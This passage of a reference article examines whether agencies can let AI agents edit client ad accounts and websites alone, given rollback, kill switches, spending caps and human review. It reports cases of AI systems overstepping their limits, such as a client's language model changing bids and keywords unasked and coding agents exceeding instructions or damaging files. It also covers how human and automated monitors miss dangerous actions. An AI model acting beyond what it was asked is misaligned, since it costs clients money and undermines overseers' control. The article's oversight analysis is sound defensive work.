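The American proposals are mainly about a different switch. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the AI Kill Switch Act would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. The bill has bipartisan support but has not become law, and ITPro suggested in the autumn that it could be months before the president signed any such legislation. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and eight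 days later a congressman introduced a House bill of the same name. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the same month, is closer to an agency's concerns because it would have the US standards institute, NIST, develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web. In California, an executive order of September 2026 asked a panel of experts to study emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks on whether the shutoffs work.

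None of this would give the account manager the switch she needs. A law could require OpenAI to be able to shut down a model and still leave the agency without a stop button. The agency can have an effective one without the developer's help, since it can revoke the agent's access to the site.

A developer's switch could still affect her. If a developer shuts down a model, every agent that depends on it stops immediately, whatever it is doing. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that this could disrupt business processes overnight. The tool-rental firm's refund agent might stop after paying a refund but before recording it, even though nobody at the firm or the agency had used a switch. An agency that has planned for a safe state will cope with this much better than one that expects to choose when its agents stop.

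The NCSC's guidance is the closest official advice to what an agency needs, because it addresses organisations that build or operate agents. The NCSC published it on 20 August 2026 as interim advice, which formal guidance will replace, and it is not law. Besides an emergency shutdown, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model. It also recommends real-time monitoring for riskier work and a named person responsible for the agent. Organisations could also avoid needing the switch. The six agencies' joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends considering lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those that have little value.

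Few organisations seem to have tested a switch. ITPro cites a survey by Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The company has an interest in alarming figures, but an agency can easily test whether it can shut down its own agents.

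TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure the response time and confirm that the agent has lost its credentials. For the tool-rental site, the account manager could set an agent to work on a copy of the site, schedule a few changes for later and press the switch. She should then keep watching the copy past both the expiry of the agent's tokens and the times of the scheduled changes. If a title changes during that time, the switch did not stop everything.

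## What do agencies that run client accounts ask for, and why?

The account manager who presses a kill switch is usually working in an account that belongs to a client. The Full-Stack Marketer, a marketing newsletter, advises businesses to give agencies access to a Google Ads account but never ownership, because whoever controls the account controls its data and billing. *Are You At Risk From Your Agency/Freelancer Restricting Ad Account Access?* (Frost, 2025) describes a freelancer who set up a client's account, then removed the client's access when the client wanted to leave.

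Agencies often use one login to reach many clients' accounts, as Google's "manager account" allows. An AI agent with that login could repeat one mistake for every client. Suppose the agency charges the tool-rental firm £500 a month, and the agent overspends by £600 because it added a zero to the daily budget. If the agency had to repay the £600, it would lose more than a month's fee. Repaying 40 similar clients for the same mistake would cost £24,000.

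It is unclear whether the agency would have to repay the money. In Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, Ruben Schruers, who runs the media consultancy Ebiquity, asks whether legal responsibility for a buying agent's mistake lies with the AI company, whoever runs the agent, or the exchange where it trades. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that standard contracts between companies and marketing agencies may not clearly identify the risks of AI in advertising.

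Agencies seem to expect to be blamed for an agent's mistakes. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* describes the agency as the one left "holding the bag" if an agent gets an ad price wrong. Jonathan Whiteside of the agency Dept, quoted in Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*, rejects "Oh, AI did it" as an excuse and wants an accountable human for every deliverable. Bhan wants the vendor's product to trace every change to a named owner. That would help establish what happened, but the client will probably still complain first to the agency it hired.

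### When a client's own AI changes the account

Nils Rooijmans runs an agency that manages pay-per-click ads for clients. In *When your client lets an LLM run Google Ads*, he describes how a client connected a language model to their Google Ads account to ask questions about performance. Without the client realising, the model also changed bidding targets and added keywords. Rooijmans had a script that emails him when anyone outside an approved list edits an account. The email arrived the next day, and he reversed the changes "in minutes".

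Almost all the exposure time passed before anyone noticed the problem. A faster undo would have saved a few minutes at most, but an hourly alert might have saved most of a day. Rooijmans believes he acted before the changes could do harm, though he gives no spending figures. The story also promotes his alert script, so it is a useful example but weak evidence of how well such alerts work.

A kill switch for the agency's own agents wouldn't have helped, because the client was running this one. Undoing the changes didn't prevent the model from making them again. Someone also had to limit or remove its access, a step Rooijmans doesn't describe. An agency should therefore ask clients which AI tools can reach their accounts, and agree with them on who will disconnect those tools in an emergency.

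### What Rooijmans requires of his own agent

Rooijmans lets an agent make some changes on its own. In Optmyzr's *Can AI Agents Really Manage Google Ads Accounts* (2026), an interview published by a company that sells advertising software, he calls agents "interns with terrifying confidence". His own agent looks for negative keywords. His original script flagged a search term only after 100 clicks without a sale. For one client, a car insurer that pays up to $70 a click, that could cost $7,000. The agent judges what the searcher probably wants, so it can act much sooner.

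The agent can also make mistakes earlier, when it suggests changes. For example, it suggested excluding searches for the Kia K3 because it assumed the insurer didn't want customers with cheap cars, but the insurer was happy to have them. Rooijmans and his team correct such mistakes in a spreadsheet, and the agent uses their feedback in later decisions.

Rooijmans thinks an agent can make changes safely only once it has written procedures, enough information about the client, and connections to the advertising platform that log every action. He gets much of the client information from a 23-question form and an hour-long call. He also gives each agent one narrow job. One agent, for example, may suggest negative keywords but may not audit accounts or rewrite ads.

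The agent gives each suggestion a confidence score. At first it needed approval for every action. Now, if the score is above 85%, it adds the negative keyword, logs the result and emails Rooijmans what it added and where. His reason for setting a threshold is "me being liable for what the agent is doing".

Rooijmans's conference slides, *Using AI Agents to Boost PPC Productivity & Profit* (2026), set out a more cautious scale. An ad group is a set of related ads and keywords within a campaign.

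| Confidence threshold | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0% | Make suggestions, each of which a person must approve |
| 75% | Add negative keywords to a single ad group |
| 85% | Do the same, and flag suggestions for a whole campaign |
| 95% | Add negative keywords to a whole campaign |

Changes that affect the whole account still go to a person. The scale is sensible because it requires more confidence for changes that could affect more of the account. However, the agent produces the score itself, and Rooijmans doesn't report how often high-scoring suggestions are wrong. Even if the scores were accurate, about 15 of every 100 suggestions that scored exactly 85% would be mistakes.

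In the interview, Rooijmans mentions neither a kill switch nor a one-action rollback. He may not need a rollback for this job, because he can read the email and delete a bad negative keyword himself. He would probably need one if the agent made hundreds of changes a night for 40 clients.

### Approval, spending caps and logs

Executives at larger agencies mostly ask for human approval and strict limits. In Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future*, Lauren Wetzel of WPP Media says her company requires "explicit controls, approval thresholds, accountable human oversight" for decisions that affect money or launch a campaign. Rebekah Shalit of Dentsu says every task still requires human oversight, including repeatable ones such as billing. David Dworin of the advertising technology company FreeWheel sees two common designs, one in which a person approves everything and another in which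 very specific controls on the agent prevent problems.

Some agencies refuse to hand certain work to AI agents at all. In Digiday's *The case against AI agents for programmatic ad buying*, agency executive Christopher Francia says his team doesn't trust agents based on language models to activate programmatic campaigns, in which software buys ad space automatically.

Agencies mainly worry about money. At a Digiday conference in May 2026, Henry Webster of the agency KSM Media said the fear that an agent might "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend" was well founded. He was describing a risk, not something that had happened. At the same event, Glenniss Richards of the drug company Bayer, an advertiser rather than an agency, said that Bayer uses spending caps and that she wants a person overseeing the bot.

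These executives have an interest in reassuring clients, so they may exaggerate how much their staff check. Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, suggests testing whether a campaign can go live before the responsible person approves it. If it can, the approval gate doesn't work. Likewise, he argues that telling an agent not to overspend is only a request, whereas the buying platform can enforce a cap.

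An approval gate also depends on who is approving. The agency Kick Point retells a case from Google Ads coach Jyll Saskin Gales, whose client asked Claude about bidding. Claude recommended a different strategy without knowing that the account had too few conversions to support it. Spending rose sharply and conversions fell until an expert found the problem. Claude only gave advice, so a person presumably decided to follow it. Kick Point uses the story to argue against replacing agencies with AI, which suits its business, but the story is a fair warning about approval by people who can't judge what they are approving.

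Agencies also want logs that explain an agent's changes. Digiday reports that the agency Rise has been testing buying agents with a supermarket client since June 2026, using an audit log from the ad technology company PubMatic. Klaudia Smykowska of Rise wants to be able to ask why an agent made a change and to reconstruct what happened. The old value is enough to roll back a change, but an account manager also has to explain to the client why it was made.

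### Who is asking for a kill switch?

No agency operator appears to have publicly asked for a manual kill switch for AI agents in those words. The demand comes from companies that sell software or advice. Fortune reports that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, uses "the kill switch" to mean the ability to pause, redirect or stop any agent in a company. *AI Agent Kill Switches*, by the consultancy Pedowitz Group, recommends a master switch, a pause for a single session and a block on particular tools or targets. Digital Applied, on its marketing blog, uses the term for automatic limits on advertising agents, such as a maximum price per click.

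Agency executives have come close to asking for rollback and kill switches. Digiday's *Who owns agentic workflows?* reports that some want industry-wide standards and guardrails to stop agents from going rogue, especially when they buy ads. AdNews' *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* quotes an agency that switches off most of Meta's AI features "to maintain control over the creative". This is a kind of manual off switch, but the agency uses it in advance rather than to interrupt an agent at work.

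One agency owner complains, in Mojo Dojo's *Meta Deployed AI and It Is Killing Our Agency*, that Meta's automated identity checks wrongly ban the agency's staff. The agency can't reverse these bans itself, so the owner wants more help from Meta's support staff, specifically a person who can look at an account and "click override".

Agencies have made few public requests for a kill switch, so vendors can't cite much demand from them to support this part of their rule. Agencies may still want one, but they can already pause a campaign or withdraw a login, so they may not think of stopping an agent as a separate feature.

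### Controls that fit an agency

An agency still has good reasons to want a stop control, and its position affects what that control should look like.

An agency needs a kill switch for each client and channel, plus one that stops everything. Digiday's *Why agentic media buying is becoming a client-by-client configuration job* reports that the agency Butler/Till has completed at least six tests of buying agents since May, and that the guardrails change with each new client, AI platform or channel. If the agent misunderstands the tool-rental firm's ads, the account manager should be able to stop that work without interrupting the agent's work on the firm's website or for the other 39 clients. If the fault is in instructions that all 40 clients share, she needs to stop everything at once.

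Separate logins make the smaller switches possible. In Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads*, Frederick Vallaeys, who runs Optmyzr, recommends giving an agent its own login with access to fewer accounts, so that no action it takes can affect the others.

An account manager should also be able to use the kill switch without an engineer. Vallaeys's agents stop when he closes his laptop, which he finds annoying. Rooijmans moved his to a rented server and talks to them through Slack, a workplace chat service, so they keep running even if he loses his phone. This is more convenient, but closing a laptop no longer stops the agents. His computer is also the only one that can connect to the server, so a colleague covering for him would need another way to stop them. A stop button in Slack would work if it triggered software separate from the agent, but a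 message asking the agent to stop would work only if the agent obeyed it.

The client needs a switch too, since it owns the account and may notice a problem while the agency is closed. It could remove the agency's access, but that would lock out the people who could repair the damage. A better switch would stop only the agent and send the account manager the name of the person who pressed it and the reason. Otherwise, she might restart the agent on Monday without knowing that the client had stopped it after running out of drills. The client should also be able to see the log for its own account, but not for others.

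Alerts need to cover more than unknown users. Vallaeys warns that an agent's changes can appear under the email address of the person who connected it. If that person is on the approved list, a script like Rooijmans's might not send an alert. Google Ads lets users filter changes by the tool that made them, so an alert could also look for unexpected tools.

Alerts can fail too, as Vallaeys learned when one of his scripts hit a 30-minute time limit on a large account. The script stopped without an error message, and nobody noticed the weekly email was missing until the client asked for the report. An alert script should therefore send a message even when it finds nothing, and another program should raise an alarm if that message is late.

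Finally, an agency needs bulk undo, so that it can reverse a flawed template at 400 locations without 400 separate rollbacks. Bhan also recommends asking whether the log records such a mistake as one systemic error or as separate entries. With separate entries, someone who sees only one may fix that location's page and leave the other 399 wrong.

But a bulk undo can affect as many locations as the original mistake. The account manager should see a preview for each location and try the undo on one before applying it to the rest. Separate clients need more care than branches of one brand. Some may want to keep the change, so she should be able to leave them out.

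### What advertising tools offer

For a single advertising account, much of this has existed for years. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Adds An Undo Feature* (2013) reported that Google added an undo button in December 2013. According to Google's *Review your account history*, users can now see two years of changes and undo most of those from the last 30 days without asking support. Exceptions include some changes to items that have since been removed.

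Vallaeys claims that the history goes back only 30 days and omits changes made in Google Ads Editor, a separate program for editing accounts in bulk. Google's page contradicts him on both points, and he may be confusing the history with the undo period. He is right that the history doesn't record why an agent made a change. Google's *Revert changes* warns that users can't automatically undo changes after posting them from Editor, though they can restore an archive of the account if they exported one beforehand. The warning presumably applies to undoing changes within Editor itself, since the online history also covers changes made there.

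Google says Ads Advisor, its AI agent for advertisers, will "ask for approval before taking action in your account", even though Google also offers an undo button. That puts Ads Advisor in the approve-to-publish tier. Other companies disagree about how much approval an agent needs. Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, notes that the marketing software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off in its definition of an agent, while Amazon's guide leaves it out.

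Adspirer's *The 3 Levels of Ad-Agent Autonomy (And Which One to Trust)* describes a product that comes closer to the vendors' rule. Customers choose one of three levels for each account. In Watch & Alert, the agent only reports problems. In Propose & Approve, it prepares changes and waits for approval. In Auto-Apply, it makes changes on its own and sends a summary with an undo link for each one. The agent is not allowed to delete a campaign in this mode, because deletion requires a separate confirmation that it never gives.

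| Control | Google Ads | Adspirer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a change | Ads Advisor asks each time | Required in Propose & Approve, but not in Auto-Apply |
| Undo | Most changes for 30 days, one row of the history at a time | A link for each change in Auto-Apply |
| Different limits for different clients | Separate logins with different access levels | A separate autonomy level for each account |
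| Undo across many clients at once | None described | None described |

Adspirer uses "reversible" loosely, since it applies the word to moving budgets between campaigns, and an undo can't recover money already spent. It also doesn't describe a kill switch. Moving an account back to Watch & Alert presumably prevents further changes, but a buyer should ask what happens to a change that has already started.

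Adspirer provides an undo link for every change but still advises agencies to keep all client accounts on Watch & Alert or Propose & Approve, so that a person signs off each change. It suggests Auto-Apply for accounts where the customer has already watched the agent work and trusts its judgement, such as the customer's own. The advice may be partly meant to reassure nervous buyers. However, Adspirer would benefit from recommending its most automated mode more widely, which makes its caution about client accounts more credible.

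## How do rollback and a kill switch decide whether an agent may act alone?

Adspirer's advice on client accounts suggests that a working undo isn't enough to decide whether an agent may act alone. An agency also needs to know how often the agent is wrong, how much a mistake costs while it is live, and whether a reviewer would have caught it.

### A rule for each type of change

The rule below compares the cost of reviewing a change with the losses the review prevents. It is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has tested it on real accounts. The example is an agent that edits an online shop's checkout page.

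| Symbol | Meaning | Checkout edit |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a change contains an error | 0.02, or one edit in 50 |
| h | Harm per hour while the error is live | $50 in lost sales |
| T | Exposure time in hours | 1 |
| R | Residue that doesn't grow with time | $0 |
| m | Share of errors that a reviewer misses | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of one review, including delay | $5, made up of $4 in staff time and $1 for the later start |

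An error costs hT + R. If the agent acts alone, the average loss per change is p(hT + R). A reviewer catches a share 1 − m of the errors, so acting alone is cheaper when:

p(1 − m)(hT + R) < c

Here, R covers only one-off residue, such as the harm done when a confidential email reaches the wrong person. Money lost by the hour is also residue, because a rollback doesn't bring it back, but hT already includes it.

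Suppose someone notices a faulty checkout edit and reverses it within an hour. The loss that a review would have prevented, averaged over all edits, is:

0.02 × 0.7 × $50 × 1 = $0.70

Spending $5 to prevent a 70-cent loss makes no sense, so the agent may act alone. Now suppose only the vendor's staff can restore the page, and the request waits 24 hours in a support queue. T rises to 25:

0.02 × 0.7 × $50 × 25 = $17.50

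The review is now worth its cost, although the agent is no worse than before.

The break-even point is just over seven hours. If the agent edits the checkout at 1 a.m. and nobody looks until 9 a.m., the figure is at least $5.60, even with an instant undo. The same edit could therefore go live without approval at 10 a.m. but should wait for a person at 1 a.m. The vendors' rule doesn't allow for this because it covers how fast a person can undo a change, but not when anyone will be there to do it.

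Waiting in a support queue doesn't always matter, either. If a wrong image caption costs $1 an hour, 25 hours of exposure raises the expected cost to only 35 cents.

### A budget change that wastes $200 an hour

Suppose the agent sets a campaign's advertising budget too high, wasting $200 an hour until someone lowers the budget or pauses the campaign. Rollback limits the loss but doesn't recover the money already wasted, as with the £600 overspend in June.

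With the same p, m and c, a review prevents an average loss of $2.80 if the waste lasts an hour and $25.20 if it lasts nine. Review breaks even at about an hour and 47 minutes, so an agency that can't promise to notice the waste within that time should review budget changes before the agent makes them.

It could also cap the loss. If the advertising platform limits the waste to an amount K, then K replaces hT + R in the formula, and the agent may act alone when:

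K < c ÷ (p(1 − m)) = $5 ÷ 0.014 ≈ $357

Below that limit, it doesn't matter how long the mistake goes unnoticed. But the cap has to cover the whole period until somebody checks, because a daily limit of $357 would allow about $2,500 of waste in a week.

### Where the rule fails

Averages are misleading when a loss is rare and very large. Suppose a database clean-up has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying records worth $40,000 to a client. A review that misses 30% of errors prevents an average loss of $2.80, so under the rule the agent may act alone. But losing $40,000 might put a small client out of business, and saving $2.20 per clean-up doesn't justify that risk.

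The answer also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance is one in 5,000 rather than one in 10,000, the figure doubles to $5.60 and the review becomes worthwhile. An agency can't tell those two rates apart by watching an agent for a few months. If a client couldn't absorb the loss, the agency should keep the approval gate or make the loss recoverable by delaying deletion, whatever the formula gives.

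The number of changes an agent makes should be capped as well as its spending, because one flaw can repeat across many accounts. Suppose an agency's agent applies the same checkout template to 40 shops. Each edit passes on its own, because its average loss of $0.70 is less than the $5 a review costs. But if the template is wrong, all 40 checkouts fail together, so a single $5 review of the template would prevent an average loss of 40 × $0.70, or $28. The break-even point is $5 ÷ $0.70, or just over seven shops, so the agent should change at most seven before a person checks the result.

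The rule is weakest for errors that nobody notices, because T then has no upper limit. A checkout fault that costs $50 an hour will cost $36,000 if nobody notices it for 30 days. A program that places a test order every hour would keep T to little more than an hour. No such program exists for an agent that has misunderstood a client's audience, so the agency would have to schedule regular checks by a person and use the interval between them as T.

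### Does reversibility decide, or a track record?

Bhan assigns approval tiers by how hard a mistake would be to undo. He argues that the AI's quality shouldn't affect the tier, because quality indicates how often the agent will be right but not how bad the rare wrong answer will be.

At the extremes, the cost of an error matters more than the quality of the agent. If an error would cost less than a review, reviewing isn't worthwhile however bad the agent is. If an error could ruin a client, a good record does little to justify letting the agent act alone. Between those extremes, quality matters too, because halving the error rate reduces the expected loss as much as halving the cost of each error.

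Bhan also considers quality. Later in the same article, he recommends running each type of work at one tier for two to four weeks and reviewing every action. Work moves up a tier if the team would have done nothing differently, and stays where it is or moves down after a single mistake with real consequences. In *AI CMO for PPC and Google Ads*, Bhan (2026) suggests revisiting the tiers after 90 days and promoting a type of change only if it has a low override rate, which is how often people rejected or modified what the AI proposed.

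If every override corrects a real error, the agency can use the override rate as an estimate of p(1 − m) without working out p and m separately. For the checkout edits, the break-even override rate is 10% when T is one hour and 0.4% when T is 25 hours.

Those two rates require very different track records. If 10% of edits needed correcting, a run of 29 without a correction would happen less than 5% of the time, so 29 clean edits are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 0.4% takes about 750 clean edits. This is probably the best argument for self-service rollback, which greatly shortens the track record an agent needs but doesn't remove the need for one.

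It also means that an agent's record should be measured in edits rather than weeks. An agent that makes 30 edits a day reaches 29 on its first day and 750 in 25 days. One that makes five a week needs six weeks to reach 29 and nearly three years to reach 750. By then, the vendor will have replaced the model several times, and the old record may not apply to the new model.

An agency should also check what each stage allows. In his advertising article, Bhan uses "approve-to-publish" for changes that go live on a schedule unless someone intervenes, rather than changes that wait for a click. He puts bid strategy changes in that tier, so the agent makes them autonomously.

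Others want to keep requiring approval for consequential actions, however good the agent's record. The six national cyber agencies hold this view, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms converging on it. The agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person's explicit, recorded decision. The formula supports this where R is large, but only if the reviewer catches errors, because a reviewer who misses nearly all of them prevents very little even when the stakes are high.

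### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest body of evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which sells them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its models through its API.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and that effective oversight means being able to intervene rather than approving every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving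 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic also advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, because it thinks this would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

This partly supports replacing approval with a stop control, but mainly when someone is watching the agent. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is often still at the keyboard. If an agent changes page titles overnight, nobody is there to interrupt it. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with safety. 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

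The study's other figures are about individual tool calls made through the software interface.

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

In the sample of nearly a million calls, 0.8% would be about 8,000 irreversible actions. The figure is also uncertain because Claude made the classifications, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons. Claude also rated each call in isolation, though earlier actions may affect whether a later one can be undone. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where saved versions make actions easier to undo than in advertising. An agency shouldn't assume that 99.2% of its own agent's actions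 are reversible.

The share of calls with some form of human involvement also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. That may be sensible, since nobody can approve hundreds of steps one by one, but it leaves complex work more reliant on whatever controls remain.

### When approval becomes routine

The checkout example assumes that a reviewer catches 70% of errors, which may be far too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

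The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an account manager would be with a client's money. Also, Anthropic ran the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer. Still, its usage data are consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of permission requests, though most requests are probably for safe commands.

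Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got better results from people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Of this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and a $5 review is supposed to be more thorough.

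The table applies these catch rates to the checkout edit with a 24-hour support queue. The rates come from different tasks, so the results only show how sensitive the rule is to m.

| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Average loss prevented by a $5 review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumption in the example | $17.50 |
| 60% | Yan, approval of every action | $15.00 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, overall | $3.40 |
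| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | $1.25 |

In the last two rows the review isn't worth $5, so the rule lets the agent act alone. That would be a bad reason to trust the agent, because each unreviewed edit still loses an average of $25. The agency should improve the review, shorten the queue or stop using the agent for this work. The rule doesn't cover those choices because it compares only two options.

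A low override rate is ambiguous for the same reason. It can come from a good agent or from reviewers who approve everything, and Bhan's promotion test doesn't separate the two. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default.

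An agency can measure m by planting known mistakes in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends that the reviewer not benefit from approval, which rules out an account manager with a monthly target for completed changes.

Asking for fewer approvals might help too. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then gets worse. When software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the software mistakenly let some of them skip review. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation is little more than a reason to test the idea with real people.

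What an approval prompt shows may matter as much as how often it appears. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 105 in which user review contributed to the damage. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups). Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests. They are at least reading the plans, though they may reject them over matters of taste. For 400 page titles, an agency would probably do better to approve the pattern and a sample of results than to approve each title separately.

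Another option is to have software do the review. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. None of these tests covered marketing.

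### Does an undo button make people careless?

People who know they can reverse a mistake may check less. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing reviewers with and without an undo button, but people relax around other safeguards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more willing to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of the 18 interviewees paid less attention there.

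A quick glance at the agent's work is reasonable as long as the safeguard covers what the agent can do. It becomes a problem when someone used to undoing changes to page titles gives the same quick glance to an email, which can't be undone once sent.

In a more worrying result from Yan, some participants set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask". They then received fewer requests than the people who decided on everything, an average of 10.9 against 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. Fatigue from too many requests can't easily explain that. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because the requests they saw depended on the rules they had chosen. Standing rules are also not the same as an undo.

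Checking for mistakes less often could cancel the benefit of a rollback. Suppose an agency checks its checkout edits every hour but relies on a support queue that can take 24 hours to reverse them, so T can reach 25 hours. It buys a product with instant undo, feels safer, and starts checking once a day. T can still reach 24 hours. An agency that installs an undo should therefore keep its old checking schedule, at least until it has measured how long it takes to notice a mistake.

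### Are the two controls necessary or sufficient?

A rollback and a kill switch aren't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Both can work perfectly and still fail to retrieve a client's customer list from a competitor's inbox, or to stop a wrong bid strategy that runs unnoticed for a fortnight. Being able to undo an action also doesn't mean the user authorised it. Kang and colleagues point out that POLAR's score rates how well someone could recover from an action, not whether the user permitted it. One of the overreaching actions in Yan's simulation was reading private messages, which left nothing to roll back even though the user had not asked for it.

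Neither control is strictly necessary. An agent with a total spending limit of $300 meets the rule in the budget example even if nobody can undo its changes. A kill switch adds little for an agent that makes one small change a day and then stops. Rooijmans's negative-keyword agent seems to work without a dedicated rollback or kill switch.

Something still has to limit the loss, and caps can't always do it. An agent that maintains thousands of pages would be useless if it could change only seven. For that kind of work, the agency needs a fast undo to keep T low and a stop control to prevent more errors during the repair. The requirement that the agency manage without the vendor's staff is also reasonable for such work, because waiting in a support queue makes T unpredictable.

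The vendors' rule therefore works best for frequent changes that can each do only modest harm and that somebody checks within hours. Edits to page titles on a monitored site fit that description. Budget increases fit only with a cap, and public statements don't fit.

### A check before removing approval

An agency could go through the following steps in order for each type of change and each client. A failure at an early step makes the later ones unnecessary.

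1. **Define the change and name its owner.** "Shortening titles on product pages" is narrow enough to assess, while "SEO" isn't. ICAEW recommends a named person who takes responsibility for the agent's access, safeguards and actions.

2. **Work out the worst case.** Include the same error on every page or account that the agent can reach. If the client couldn't absorb the loss, or if money wouldn't repair it, keep the gate and go no further.

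3. **Set the caps.** The platform should enforce a limit on total spending and a limit on the number of changes between human checks. The agent must not be able to raise either one.

4. **Measure the reviewers.** Plant at least 20 known errors among ordinary changes over a few weeks and record how many get through. If reviewers miss most of them, fix the review before using its results to judge the agent.

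5. **Count the overrides.** Use the number of changes, not the number of weeks. Start again if the vendor changes the model or the agency rewrites the agent's instructions.

6. **Rehearse both controls against the clock.** Put a known error on a test page that has the same alerts as the live site. Do it at an awkward time, such as a Saturday night, and don't warn the person on duty. That person must stop the agent and restore the page with their own login and without contacting the vendor. Record the time to notice, the time to stop and the time to restore. After several rehearsals, use the slowest total as T.

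7. **Apply the rule, then repeat it with p and T doubled.** If the answer changes, the evidence is too thin, and the gate should stay for now.

8. **Remove the gate for a small share of the work.** AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the engineer Sachin Gupta, proposes releasing changes to an agent's instructions to 5% of a test group first and comparing error rates before going further. The same approach would suit a new permission: 20 titles at one client, then 100, then the site.

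Gupta suggests a target of under five minutes for shutting an agent down, as a starting point to adjust. Five minutes is fast enough for an agent that edits page titles but could be far too long for one that issues refunds. He also warns that a configuration change can break a kill switch, and that nobody may notice until they need it. Rehearsing a shutdown every quarter and after every major configuration change would catch most such failures.

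The agency should write down in advance when approval comes back. The gate should return if:

- a rehearsal fails, or a real repair takes longer than the T that justified removing the gate;
- an error reaches a cap, or turns up only because a client complained;
- spot checks find errors more often than the agency assumed;
- the log has a gap, or contains a change that nobody can explain;
- the agent gets a new model, new instructions, a new tool or wider access;
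- nobody who can stop the agent and restore its changes is on duty.

The last condition will apply on many nights and weekends, so the agency should have software turn the approval requirement back on at those times. At other times, anyone on the team or at the client should be able to restore the requirement immediately. Only the named owner should be able to remove it again, after repeating whichever steps the failure has called into question.
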